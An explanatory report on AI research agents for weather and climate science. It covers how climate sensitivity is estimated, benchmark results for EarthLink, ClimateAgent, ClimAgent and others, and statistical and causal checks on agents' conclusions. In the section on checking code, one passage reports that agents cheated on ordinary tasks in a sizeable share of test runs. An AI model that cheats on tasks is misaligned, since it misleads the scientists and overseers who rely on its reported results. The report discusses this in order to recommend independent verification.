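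Extra carbon dioxide makes the Earth lose less heat to space than it receives from the sun. The planet warms, and as it does so it gives off more heat, until the two flows balance again. A simple equation describes the process:

N = F + λT

N is the energy imbalance in watts per square metre, and T is the warming in degrees. F is the imbalance that the carbon dioxide causes before the surface has warmed. λ (lambda) is the change in the imbalance for each degree of warming. It is negative because warming reduces the imbalance.

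To estimate F and λ, scientists often quadruple the carbon dioxide in a climate model all at once and run the model for about 150 years. Quadrupling gives a stronger signal than doubling, so random changes from year to year matter less. The deep ocean takes much longer than 150 years to warm, so the run ends before the energy is back in balance. They therefore draw a straight line through the yearly values of N and T and extend it to where N is zero.

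Suppose the line gives F = 7.4 and λ = −1.0. After three degrees of warming, the imbalance is 7.4 − 3 = 4.4 watts per square metre, and it reaches zero at 7.4 degrees. Quadrupling is two doublings, and each contributes roughly half of F, so the estimate for one doubling is half of 7.4, or 3.7 degrees.

An agent has to make several choices to get there.

**Understanding the question.** "The warming from doubled carbon dioxide" can also mean the transient climate response, which is the warming at the time of doubling if carbon dioxide rises by one per cent a year. Doubling takes about 70 years at that rate, and the ocean is still warming by then, so the figure is lower than the eventual warming. If the agent chooses this meaning, it might correctly calculate two degrees as the answer to a question the scientist did not ask. The scientist could spot this mistake at once in the plan, but less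 easily in the final number.

The agent must find data from two runs of the same climate model, one with quadrupled carbon dioxide and a control run with carbon dioxide at the pre-industrial level. From each run it needs the surface air temperature, the incoming sunlight, the reflected sunlight and the heat that escapes to space. Climate archives also contain versions of the reflected sunlight and escaping heat with the effect of clouds removed. The escaping heat is usually named "rlut" and its cloud-free version "rlutcs". If the agent picks the cloud-free files, its result will leave out how clouds respond to warming, which is one of the main reasons climate models' results differ.

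**Writing the code.** The program has to turn monthly values into yearly averages and average them over the whole globe. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, a box at 60 degrees north has half the area of one at the equator, so the program must give it half the weight. Otherwise the polar regions, including the fast-warming Arctic, will count too much. The program then subtracts the reflected sunlight and outgoing heat from the incoming sunlight to get N. It must also subtract the values in the control run, because some climate models have a small energy imbalance even when nothing has changed.

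In many models the points follow a slight curve, because the pattern of warming shifts over time and the imbalance shrinks more slowly in later years. The agent therefore has to decide which years to use when fitting the line. Using only the first 20 usually gives a steeper line and a lower estimate. The choice is partly a matter of judgement, so the report should state it.

When interpreting the result, the agent must halve the warming. It should also say that the number describes one climate model. To learn about the real Earth, a scientist would have to compare many models and consider other evidence, such as past climates.

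Most of these mistakes produce a reasonable-looking answer:

| What the agent does | Fitted line | Warming per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the standard method | N = 7.4 − 1.0T | 3.7 degrees |
| Uses the cloud-free files | N = 8.0 − 1.6T | 2.5 degrees |
| Uses only the first 20 years | N = 8.4 − 1.3T | 3.2 degrees |
| Leaves in an imbalance of 0.5 watts from the control run | N = 7.9 − 1.0T | 3.95 degrees |
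| Gives the poles too much weight, so that T is 20 per cent too high | N = 7.4 − 0.83T | 4.4 degrees |
| Forgets to halve the result | N = 7.4 − 1.0T | 7.4 degrees |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded in its 2021 assessment that the true value is very likely between two and five degrees. Only the last answer in the table falls outside that range. In the other cases, the program runs without an error message, the chart shows a tidy line, and the number looks plausible. A reviewer agent would have to inspect the files and the code, or compare the answer with a published value for the same climate model.

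In the test, Guo and colleagues found that EarthLink chose the correct simulations and applied the standard methods. Its estimates of both the equilibrium and the transient warming fell within the IPCC's ranges. These results are encouraging, particularly the choice of simulations, which an agent could easily get wrong. But the ranges are so wide that an estimate could fall within them despite most of the errors in the table.

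The researchers also told EarthLink to estimate the equilibrium warming without fitting a line. It took the temperature near the end of the run, when the climate was close to balance, and scaled it down to a doubling of carbon dioxide. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the result was less accurate but thought the attempt showed a human-like physical intuition.

With the illustrative figures, a run that ends at six degrees of warming still has an imbalance of 1.4 watts per square metre, so halving the warming gives 3.0 degrees instead of 3.7. The scaling may have introduced another error. Guo and colleagues write that EarthLink assumed a linear relationship between the carbon dioxide concentration and its effect on the energy balance. Quadrupling adds three times as much carbon dioxide as doubling, so taken literally, this assumption would mean dividing the warming by three, which gives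 2.0 degrees. But they may have meant only that each doubling has the same effect, which is roughly correct and would give 3.0.

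## How well do AI agents do weather and climate research?

The launch reports on ZHU·GE included no test results, so the evidence here comes from similar agents. The best of these agents produce useful analyses when a scientist sets a well-defined task, but they rarely get every part of a long project right.

These agents' scores are only a rough guide to ZHU·GE's performance. EarthLink is the most similar agent that has been tested, since it comes from the same laboratory and is built for a related science. But an agent's performance depends on its language model and the software around it, and the launch reports describe neither. The software alone can make a large difference. In a test of an agent called ClimateAgent, two other systems compared with it both ran on GPT-5 but scored 3.3 and 6.3 out of 10.

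Most of the tests used language models that newer ones have overtaken, so ZHU·GE may do better than the scores suggest. But its task is also harder. The agents in these tests usually received a clear question that experts already knew how to answer, often with the dataset specified. ZHU·GE is supposed to choose its own approach, and some of its data may be original weather records with gaps and changes in station location. The tests are therefore probably a better guide to the kinds of mistakes ZHU·GE would make than to its exact scores.

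### Tests by the agents' own developers

Guo and colleagues gave EarthLink 36 tasks. Twenty-three needed only simple statistics, such as mapping the average temperature in climate models and comparing it with observations. Six required a physical diagnosis, such as estimating the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and six required more complex reasoning, such as telling two types of El Niño apart. The last task was to narrow the range of projected temperatures in Africa. They also defined a higher level, at which an agent would develop its own ideas and design its own experiments, but did not test EarthLink on it. That level is closest to what ZHU·GE's developers describe.

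The tasks are less varied than one might expect from their number, because seven of them involve the same comparison between models and observations, each for a different variable, from evaporation to sea ice.

Five climate scientists marked EarthLink's work, with three reviewers for each task. They gave the plan, the code and the charts scores from 1 to 5. EarthLink scored at least 4 in 16 of the 36 tasks, or 44 per cent. It was best at planning and worst at charts.

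Guo and colleagues call a score of 4 practically useful and compare it to the work of a junior researcher. Elsewhere in the paper, they call work that scores above 4 "expert-level". No junior researcher did the tasks, so the junior researcher comparison describes a point on the scale and is not a measured result. It covers planning, programming and presenting an analysis that somebody else has chosen. It does not cover speed or other parts of a junior researcher's job, such as noticing that a question makes no sense or finding a new one. Guo and colleagues write that EarthLink can shorten complex analyses from months to days, but they did not time any scientists on the same work.

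Work that scores 4 can also have faults. The code can need more than 15 rounds of debugging, as long as the final results are correct. If the 4 is an average, as the methods section suggests, work with a 5 for its plan, a 4 for its code and a 3 for its chart would qualify. A chart that scores 3 can have obvious errors in its axis labels or units.

EarthLink's developers also wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. They did not compare EarthLink with another agent, or with the models it used, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, without the agent software, so it is unclear how much their software improved on the models.

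*CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which presents the ClimateAgent system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, does include such a comparison. Its 85 tasks covered six kinds of weather and climate event. Each task specified the data to use and the files to produce, and the hardest 30 also required the agent to operate specialised outside software. Three graduate students in atmospheric science, all co-authors, wrote the tasks and a reference solution for each.

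The researchers compared ClimateAgent with two other systems. In the simpler one, GPT-5 wrote up to four complete programs for a task, and the system kept the first that ran. The other was the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, which also used GPT-5 but could run its code and revise it. The researchers describe the comparison as a test of design with the language model held constant, which implies that ClimateAgent used GPT-5 too. ClimateAgent differs mainly in that it divides a task into steps, gives them to specialised agents and checks the files that pass between them.

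Another language model, GPT-4o, marked the reports out of 10 for readability, scientific rigour, completeness and visual quality:

| Subject | Tasks | GPT-5 alone | Copilot | ClimateAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | 15 | 3.05 | 6.78 | 7.32 |
| Drought | 15 | 7.87 | 6.87 | 8.57 |
| Extreme rain and snow | 15 | 0.62 | 5.58 | 8.43 |
| Heatwaves | 10 | 3.98 | 8.30 | 9.15 |
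| Sea surface temperature | 15 | 4.28 | 8.10 | 8.88 |
| Tropical cyclones | 15 | 0.00 | 2.65 | 7.85 |
| All tasks | 85 | 3.26 | 6.27 | 8.32 |

Much of ClimateAgent's lead over GPT-5 alone comes from completing more tasks. ClimateAgent produced a report for all 85 tasks, while GPT-5 alone failed on 35. If those 35 all scored zero, GPT-5's other 50 reports averaged about 5.5, which is still well below ClimateAgent's 8.32 but much closer to it than GPT-5's overall average.

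Most of the failures were ordinary programming errors. In nine cases, the program was written for a table of a different shape or used a variable that did not exist. In six, it sent a badly formed request to a data archive. In a task comparing the real path of Typhoon Noru in 2022 with its path in a reanalysis, the GPT-5 program stopped because it tried to pick the longest track from a list it had not filled properly. ClimateAgent split the job into ten steps and finished it.

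ClimateAgent's lowest mark was 7.75 for completeness, so its reports lost more marks for omissions than for any other fault. The test is less reliable at detecting wrong numbers, because GPT-4o judged each report's text and figures but not the program behind them. A clear, well-illustrated report could still have scored well with a mistake in the calculation.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a different system with almost the same name, ClimAgent, which can use 30 databases, 150 specialised tools and thousands of papers and reports. Its developers also created the test, ClimaBench, by having a language model extract problems and their solutions from 1,000 publications. The problems range from finding a dataset to predicting the weather and recommending a policy. The paper gives the number of problems as 220 in one place and 320 in others.

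The researchers ran ClimAgent on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. On problems from 2000 to 2024, it scored between 8.92 and 8.98 out of 10, compared with 6.29 to 6.45 for the same models without an agent. The best of four other research agents scored 7.92. Results were similar on problems from 2025, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers.

The top scores warrant some caution. ClimAgent's published overall score on GPT-4o is 8.92, but its four component scores average only 8.59. For most rival agents, the overall score equals the average. ClimAgent would still lead with 8.59, but by a smaller margin.

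GPT-4o was again the judge. To check its marking, five senior PhD students marked 100 of ClimAgent's solutions by the same criteria. Their average mark was 8.94, and GPT-4o's was 8.89. The students only marked ClimAgent's work, but the paper labels their marks "Human Team", so a reader could easily think that ClimAgent had almost matched human scientists at the tasks. The close averages also support GPT-4o's marking less than they seem to, because two judges can disagree about many individual answers and still give the same average.

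One example in the paper went badly wrong. A user asked ClimAgent about the path of Typhoon Doksuri in 2023 and its effect on China's weather. ClimAgent found the storm in a typhoon database and tried twice to draw its track. It then searched for the storm's effects in PubMed, a database of medical literature, apparently because some of its tools came from Biomni, an agent for biomedical research. That search failed because a piece of software was missing, and a general web search also failed.

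ClimAgent then based its answer on "typical typhoon impacts". It wrote that Doksuri had fluctuated between tropical storm and tropical depression strength and had probably brought heavy rain and flooding. Doksuri actually became a super typhoon, and its remnants contributed to disastrous floods around Beijing. ClimAgent stated that its summary was general, but the database it had just opened contained the storm's wind speeds, and better use of them would have prevented the error about strength.

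All three development teams wrote their own tests and may have unintentionally chosen the kinds of problems their systems handle well. The tests also differ, so ClimAgent's higher score (8.9, against 8.3 for ClimateAgent) does not mean it is better.

### Newer tests that check the numbers

*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from several companies on 403 Earth science tasks, on subjects including weather, air quality, water, farming and tropical cyclones. It is more independent than the three earlier tests because the researchers, most of them at a university in Abu Dhabi, did not build the leading models they tested, although they did build the software that lets the models use tools. Many tasks take 50 to 60 steps, and human reviewers rejected about half of the proposed questions.

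TerraBench counts a numerical answer as correct if it is within a permitted error of the true value. If the correct temperature is 20 degrees and the permitted error is half a degree, an answer of 20.4 is correct and 21 is not. A second score gives partial credit, which halves with each further half degree of error, so 21 degrees would earn half a point.

The best model in the published results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 59.2 out of 100 for its use of tools, but only 22.9 per cent of its answers were within the permitted error. GPT-5.5 was close behind, with 21.0 per cent. Partial credit raises Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer score only to 28.4. Its wrong answers therefore earned about 7 per cent of full credit on average, so most were far off or missing.

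The AI models often chose a suitable tool but gave it the wrong inputs. They performed especially poorly on tasks involving simulations, which is a concern if ZHU·GE is to test causes by rerunning past summers in a simulation.

Stronger models released since then also struggle with difficult scientific work. The Terminal-Bench team and researchers at Stanford University tested agents on 70 research tasks that experts selected from several sciences, including Earth science. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 30 per cent of them. That figure covers all the sciences together, so it gives only a general idea of how the model would do on weather.

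*SIREN* (2026), a paper on an agent for extreme-weather warnings, notes that existing tests focus on scientific analysis and leave out practical decisions, such as whether to issue a warning. This gap matters less for ZHU·GE, a research platform, than it would for a forecasting assistant.

### Where does the 3 per cent figure come from?

When Zhou Bowen presented Duanyan in July 2026, he said AI's success rate in programming had risen from under 5 per cent to over 88 per cent in a year and a half, CNR reported. But over the same period, he said, leading models had stayed at about 3 per cent on the Allen Institute's test of end-to-end scientific research. He said they also mostly failed a test that his laboratory had developed with about 100 scientists.

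Judging by the description and the figure, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) test that CNR calls "N2N" is almost certainly E2E-Bench-Hard, where "E2E" means "end to end". Ai2 describes the easier version as the "decathlon" of AI-assisted research, because an agent has to do everything from designing an experiment to writing up the results. The hard version keeps its research problems at full complexity.

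Both versions belong to a collection of more than 2,400 problems, which Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) used to test 57 agents in *AstaBench*. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of Ai2's own agents each completed 3 per cent of the hard end-to-end tasks and the others completed none. There are 40 of these tasks, so the two agents presumably completed one each.

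Zhou's figure therefore has a source, but it describes agents from 2025. Bragg and colleagues published their results nine months before his speech, so those results alone cannot show 18 months without progress.

The definition of completion is strict. In one task, the agent must test whether adding common-sense knowledge improves a program that recognises emotions in conversations. It receives the hypothesis, the versions to compare and the measure of success, and must write the software, run the experiment, analyse the results and produce a report.

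Each task has 8 to 17 requirements. A language model checks every requirement against the report, the code and the output files together, so an agent cannot get credit for describing an experiment it never ran. The score is the share of requirements the agent meets, but the task counts as complete only if the agent meets them all.

By September 2026, the Qiushi Engine, a research agent from Zhejiang University, had reached an average score of 0.816 and fully completed 4 of the 40 tasks. This 10 per cent completion rate was more than three times the rate in Ai2's earlier results. The agent ran on a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A task took it 9.7 hours on average and cost about $15.

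The most common omission in the projects, found in 16 tasks, was repeating the experiment and checking the results statistically. Without that step, an agent cannot tell a real effect from luck. In climate research, an agent that skipped it could see a few wet summers follow snowy springs and derive a forecasting rule that does not work.

More computing did not reliably improve results. One run earned a perfect score with 15 million tokens, while another used 103 million and scored 0.67. The three longest projects took between 29 and 54 hours, and none met every requirement.

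All 40 tasks are in computer science, where an agent can run a new experiment whenever it needs one, rather than wait years for more weather observations. But many climate studies apply standard calculations to well-known datasets, which may be easier than building new software. It is therefore hard to predict whether the Qiushi Engine would do better or worse on weather research.

In October 2026, *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result across a wider range of subjects. It tested ten agents on reproducing 93 published findings in 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59 per cent of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 findings (14 per cent). Together, the ten agents reproduced 22. The agents could often build a plausible model and run a simulation, but they were weakest at validating the results.

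### Can agents operate scientific software?

An agent has to operate some scientific programs through menus and buttons, as a person would. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested this ability in 12 language models that can interpret images, using 146 tasks that included drawing molecules, analysing images of tissue and running physical simulations. At each step, the model received a screenshot and replied with mouse clicks or typing, usually for up to 100 steps. An automatic checker then inspected the saved files and the state of the program, and gave partial credit for incomplete work.

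The strongest agent scored about 70 per cent on average and about 40 per cent on the hardest tasks. These scores include partial credit, so the agent did not necessarily complete 70 per cent of the tasks. The models tested were recent, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so outdated technology does not explain the failures.

None of the tasks used weather software. The closest were six tasks with geographic data, in which an agent might trace features on a map. ZHU·GE probably depends less on being able to use a mouse, since it can presumably call its 5,000 code tools directly. But it would need that ability to operate, for example, a forecaster's workstation that only works with a mouse.

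### Why can an agent do the steps but not the whole project?

Suppose that a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So an agent that seems very reliable at each step would fail in almost two projects out of three. To succeed in nine out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

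The Qiushi Engine's results fit this pattern well. It met 82 per cent of the requirements, and tasks had an average of 12.7 requirements each. If the requirements were independent, it would meet all of them in about 8 per cent of tasks (0.82^12.7 ≈ 0.08). It actually did so in 10 per cent. The older agents completed up to about 70 per cent of the steps, for which the same calculation gives about 1 per cent. The best of them achieved 3 per cent.

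Steps are rarely independent in practice. In a task about extracting details of medicines from medical texts, the Qiushi Engine lacked the language models the experiment required, so it also lost the marks for everything that depended on them. When errors cluster like this, some projects have many and others have none, so more projects succeed than the simple calculation predicts for the same average reliability.

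Agents can also correct mistakes, which changes the result considerably. If an agent that gets 5 per cent of its steps wrong can find and fix some of those errors, its chances improve as follows:

| Share of errors it fixes | Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| 80 per cent | 99% | 82% |
| 95 per cent | 99.75% | 95% |

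The simplest way for an agent to recover from a failure is to try again. When ClimateAgent needs data, it writes eight versions of the download program and runs them in turn until one works. If each version independently had a 50 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 99.6 per cent of the time. But if the agent has misunderstood which region the scientist means, all eight versions may request data for the wrong region. The first will run without an error, so the agent won't try another.

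Errors that stop a program are therefore much easier to fix than errors that only change the answer. Suppose that 3 per cent of steps stop the program and another 2 per cent give a wrong result without warning. If the agent repairs nothing, about 54 out of 100 projects finish, of which 36 are right and 18 contain a hidden error. If it correctly repairs every step that stops the program, all 100 finish, but only 67 are right.

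The agent now delivers almost twice as many correct reports, but it also delivers 33 wrong ones instead of 18. About one in three finished reports is wrong in either case, so ClimateAgent's perfect completion rate is weak evidence that its answers are correct. To make the finished reports more trustworthy, the agent or a scientist has to find the hidden errors. Catching half of them would raise the number of correct reports from 67 to 82.

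## How can its results be checked?

Gao reported that ZHU·GE's conclusions rest on massive amounts of data and that scientists can analyse and verify them. This does not mean that anyone has verified them, and it leaves open who will do so and how.

If the agent reports that snowy springs on the Tibetan Plateau bring wet summers further east, it could be wrong in three ways. The program may have paired the wrong years, the link may be a coincidence, or the link may be real but something other than snow may cause the rain. Each possibility needs its own check, because ruling out one doesn't rule out the others.

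### Did the code do what the scientist meant?

A good way to test a program is to run it on invented data with a known answer. A scientist could invent snow amounts for 40 springs, then set each summer's rain to 500 millimetres plus 30 for every unit of extra snow, with some random variation. A correct program should report an effect close to 30 millimetres per unit, while one that mistakenly pairs each spring with the following year's summer will report almost no effect.

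The scientist can also shuffle the years in the real data, which destroys any true link. If the program keeps finding a link after repeated shuffles, the program is faulty.

These tests take seconds and need little knowledge of climate. But they use invented data, which have no relocated stations or broken rain gauges, so they can't reveal errors in the real records. They also can't show that the agent misunderstood a word such as "spring"; somebody has to read the plan to catch that. Guo and colleagues think AI in science can be trustworthy only if people can inspect its workflow.

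A second person or agent can also write a new program from the same plan. If its result differs from the original, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the programs share no code and were written by different language models.

The agent should not be the only one to run these tests, since some agents cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model, in tests for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety results launched in December 2026.

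### Could the link be a coincidence?

Scientists usually measure a link like this with a correlation, which is 0 if snow and rain have no straight-line relationship and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. By convention, a correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. With 40 independent years of data, it has to be above about 0.31 to meet that standard.

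The 5 per cent applies to a single test. If an agent runs 20 independent tests and no real link exists, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So an agent that tries 20 worthless ideas, perhaps in a single afternoon, will find something "significant" almost two times out of three.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at about 5 per cent, but each link then has to be stronger:

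| Tests tried | Chance of a false positive without correction | Corrected level for each test | Correlation needed over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 0.40 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

The correction only works if the reader knows how many tests the agent ran. A correlation of 0.42 is good evidence if it was the only one tested, but weak evidence if it was the best of 50. The report could show the same chart and number in both cases, so the agent has to record every attempt, including those it abandoned after a quick look at a map. Duanyan's logs could provide this record if ZHU·GE has inherited them.

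Correcting for many tests also makes real correlations easier to miss. If the true correlation is 0.4, a 40-year record has about a 73 per cent chance of passing the ordinary test, but only about a 31 per cent chance of passing one corrected for 20 tests. The correction can be too strict when the tests overlap. Snow on the western plateau is part of snow on the whole plateau, for example, so tests of the two are not independent. It is usually better to ask the agent for one well-argued test than to let it run 50 and correct for them afterwards.

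### How much information is in 40 years?

Climate records often contain less information than their length suggests, because one year resembles the next. A warm ocean tends to stay warm, so a second warm year partly repeats the first. For the average of a series, a common estimate of the number of independent values is:

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

Here n is the number of years and r is the correlation between one year and the next. The formula assumes that the correlation fades steadily as the years get further apart. With 40 years and r = 0.5, it gives 40 × 0.5/1.5, or about 13.

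If yearly temperatures typically vary by half a degree around their average, a program that treats the 40 values as independent will give the average a margin of error of about 0.15 degrees, but the correct margin is about 0.27 degrees. A difference of 0.2 degrees from another period, whose average is known precisely, would look real even though it could easily be due to chance.

This kind of memory affects the test of a link between two series only if both have it. The usual estimate replaces r with the product of the two year-to-year correlations. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and 40 years count as 24. The correlation between the series then has to exceed about 0.40 rather than 0.31. If summer rain has no memory, the product is zero and all 40 years count, however persistent the snow is.

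Neighbouring places resemble each other too. If an agent finds the same link at 400 grid points, the results may amount to only one piece of evidence, because one large weather system can bring rain to all of them.

Trends can also produce misleading correlations. If spring snow has declined since 1980 and summer rain has increased, the two series will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. Scientists usually remove the trends, then check whether an unusually snowy spring, compared with those in the years around it, is still followed by an unusual summer.

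### Data the agent has not seen

A more convincing test uses data that played no part in the search. The CMA could give the agent data from 1980 to 2009 and withhold data from 2010 to 2024. The agent might try 1,000 ideas on the earlier data, but only the one it chose would be tested on the later data, and only once. If that idea were false, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing.

The CMA is still connecting data to ZHU·GE, so it could leave some years out on purpose.

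The later years can serve as a test only once. If the agent sees that its idea failed, adjusts it and tests it again on those years, they become part of the search. Someone other than the agent should therefore keep the data and count the attempts.

Fifteen years are also a weak test. A link with a true correlation of 0.4 would fail it about seven times out of ten, so a failure would not prove the idea false. Holding back more years would make the test stronger but leave the agent less data to learn from.

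Using a language model also makes it harder to test ideas against past summers. Even if the agent has never opened the rainfall data for 2020, its language model was probably trained on accounts of that summer's floods along the Yangtze, and its literature library may contain papers that explain them. An idea that fits 2020 is therefore not quite a prediction. Only future summers avoid this problem completely, and they provide just one new test a year.

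### Does it beat a simple forecast?

If snow helps to predict rain, the agent should be able to produce hindcasts, which are forecasts for past summers. Each hindcast may use only what was known at the time. A program that forecasts 1995 using normal rainfall calculated from all the years to 2024 breaks this rule, because the calculation includes data from after 1995.

Forecast skill compares the errors with those of a simple reference, such as forecasting the long-term average every year:

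skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the reference)

Squaring makes large errors count more and stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. In this invented example, the long-term average is 500 millimetres:

| Summer | Actual rain (mm) | Forecast (mm) | Squared error of forecast | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 470 | 400 | 2,500 |
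| 2 | 560 | 530 | 900 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 520 | 540 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 430 | 480 | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| Mean | | | 1,050 | 2,850 |

The skill is 1 − 1,050/2,850, or about 0.63. A perfect forecast scores 1, one only as good as predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Four summers are far too few to trust the result, but the calculation is the same for 40.

A statistically significant link may still be of little use for forecasting. If a linear fit is used to forecast rain from snow, its skill compared with always forecasting the average is at best about the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.31, just enough to be significant over 40 years, gives a skill of at most about 0.1. That might interest a scientist studying the monsoon but would be of little use to someone managing a reservoir.

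How good a forecast looks also depends on what it is compared with. In a warming climate, almost any sensible temperature forecast beats the average of the past 60 years, because nearly all recent years have been warmer than that. The average of the last ten years is harder to beat. The forecast that the weather service already issues is harder still, and it is the one a new method would have to improve on.

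### Is the snow really the cause?

A link can pass all these tests without being causal. Sun Tao reported an example from Guo Lei, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, at the Academy's forum in Zhengzhou on 29 and 30 October 2026: cocks regularly crow before sunrise, but they do not make the sun rise. A hindcast that used crowing to predict sunrise would still be very accurate.

El Niño could play a similar role in the snow study. If it brings more snow to the plateau and more rain to eastern China, snow will predict rain without affecting it. The agent could check whether the link holds in years without El Niño, although this would leave fewer years of data.

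Researchers can also test a physical explanation by checking what else it predicts. Suppose the agent proposes that deep snow reflects sunlight and wets the soil as it melts, which keeps the plateau cool and changes the monsoon winds. Snowy springs should then bring wetter soil in May, cooler air over the plateau in June, and different winds before the rain arrives. If the soil is no wetter and the air no cooler, the explanation is wrong, even if snow and rain are strongly linked.

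Conservation laws make some explanations easy to rule out, because energy and water can't appear from nowhere. Melting a kilogram of ice takes 334,000 joules. Extra snow equivalent to 50 millimetres of water has a mass of 50 kilograms per square metre, so melting it takes about 16.7 million joules per square metre, or around 6.4 watts per square metre over 30 days. If the agent claims that melting this snow alone removed 50 watts per square metre for a month, it has made a mistake. Reflected sunlight might make up the difference, but the agent would have to show that separately.

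The same laws can expose faults in AI weather models, which learn from data and often have no such laws built in. *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether these models conserve energy and mass and keep a physical balance, as well as how accurate they are. Scientists from both of ZHU·GE's developers, the CMA and Shanghai AI Laboratory, helped write this review. It gives the example of some AI models trained on today's climate, which drift towards temperatures that are too low when applied to a warmer one. A scientist, or an agent that looks for causes, could mistake this error for a real physical effect when trying to explain the model's behaviour. Software that explains an AI model's output may not reveal the mistake, since different methods can give conflicting explanations.

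**Rerunning the summer.** The most direct test of cause would be to simulate the same summer with and without the extra snow. One run of each is not enough, because tiny differences at the start can grow into different weather. Suppose rain varies by 60 millimetres from run to run and the snow adds 20. With one run of each, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 85 millimetres, which hides the snow's effect. With 72 runs of each, the typical chance difference falls to 10 millimetres, and the effect starts to become detectable.

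At the forum, Zhou Tianjun of the Institute of Atmospheric Physics described using very large sets of simulations to separate human influence on the climate from natural variation. An agent could set up and analyse these simulations, but somebody would still have to provide the computing power.

A finding can be checked against another dataset or model, and it is more believable if it appears in data with different weaknesses. For example, a study of rainfall in the ERA5 reanalysis can be checked against rain gauges. Luo and colleagues note that ERA5 also has known errors in the strength of tropical cyclones. A second reanalysis is a less independent check because it uses many of the same observations. Climate models can also share code and assumptions, so several may make the same mistake.

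According to Luo and colleagues, expert groups of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) are developing common tests to compare AI, physics-based and mixed forecasting models. As far as the public record shows, there is no similar test for the conclusions of research agents in weather science.

### Does more data bring more understanding?

Scientists at the Zhengzhou forum were enthusiastic about AI but doubted that data would be enough. Guo Huadong, an Academy member, said the field's goals were to see the Earth clearly, understand it, predict it, and work out how it would develop under different conditions. Sun Tao, who reported these remarks, added that more data does not automatically deepen scientific understanding.

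Zheng Yongfei, another member, said that qualitative judgement comes before quantitative analysis. If scientists misjudge the nature of a problem, he said, even the most complex model and the greatest computing power can mislead them.

Li Xin's comparison with Go, whose rules are fully known, helps to explain why. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn from its mistakes without a human teacher, because the rules determine who won each game. A climate agent has no such definitive check on its conclusions. Satellites have observed snow on the plateau for a few dozen springs, each under slightly different conditions, and nobody can replay one to see what would have happened without the snow. Researchers can simulate that spring in a model, but the model's own rules are only approximately right.

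Ten petabytes of data are therefore less useful for some questions than one might expect. More radars and finer grids give a much better picture of each storm, and a study of thunderstorms can draw on thousands of cases. But better radars and grids add no summers to the record of the 1980s, and the number of years is the main limit for the snow question.

Shen Shuzhong is a geologist at Nanjing University whose team has built an AI model of the fossil record. In an interview with Jin Feng (2026), *中国科学院院士沈树忠*, he compared AI to a detective that finds promising clues in huge datasets, such as a forgotten period when the environment and living species changed together. He said some of the clues are wrong, and that geologists' knowledge has to guide the calculations to keep them from becoming aimless "statistical games".

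### Is checking getting cheaper?

Agents' speed makes false positives easy to produce, but it also makes them easier to expose, because agents can do much of the checking too. An agent that can run 50 versions of an analysis can also report all 50. A link that appears in 46 of them, across different datasets, months and regions, does not depend on one lucky choice, while a link that appears in only three may be a false positive. This check works only if the agent shows everything it did.

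Luo Xiangang, who directs the Academy's Institute of Optics and Electronics, has seen this benefit in his own field. He told Guangming Daily (*结果“一键输出”，科研过程还重要吗*, 2026) that AI has changed the efficiency of verification more than the logic of discovery. Simulations that once took months can now take hours. He also said that AI needs a clearly defined goal, and that choosing it is the crucial step in research.

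Agents may also keep a better record of their work than people do. A scientist who tries six versions of a chart may keep only the last and may not remember the others. An agent's software can save each version automatically, and People's Daily described the Chinese earthquake agent as traceable throughout. But even a complete record is useful only if somebody reads it, which takes time when there are hundreds of steps.

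Weather research should benefit from AI more than most sciences. Mihai Codreanu, a research economist at Google, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can test ideas on a computer, though they still need computing power and good data. Biologists have to test theirs in a laboratory. In materials science, Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystals, but experiments have confirmed less than 0.2 per cent of them, according to Xinhua's *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026).

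So far, however, ideas seem to be accumulating faster than scientists can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

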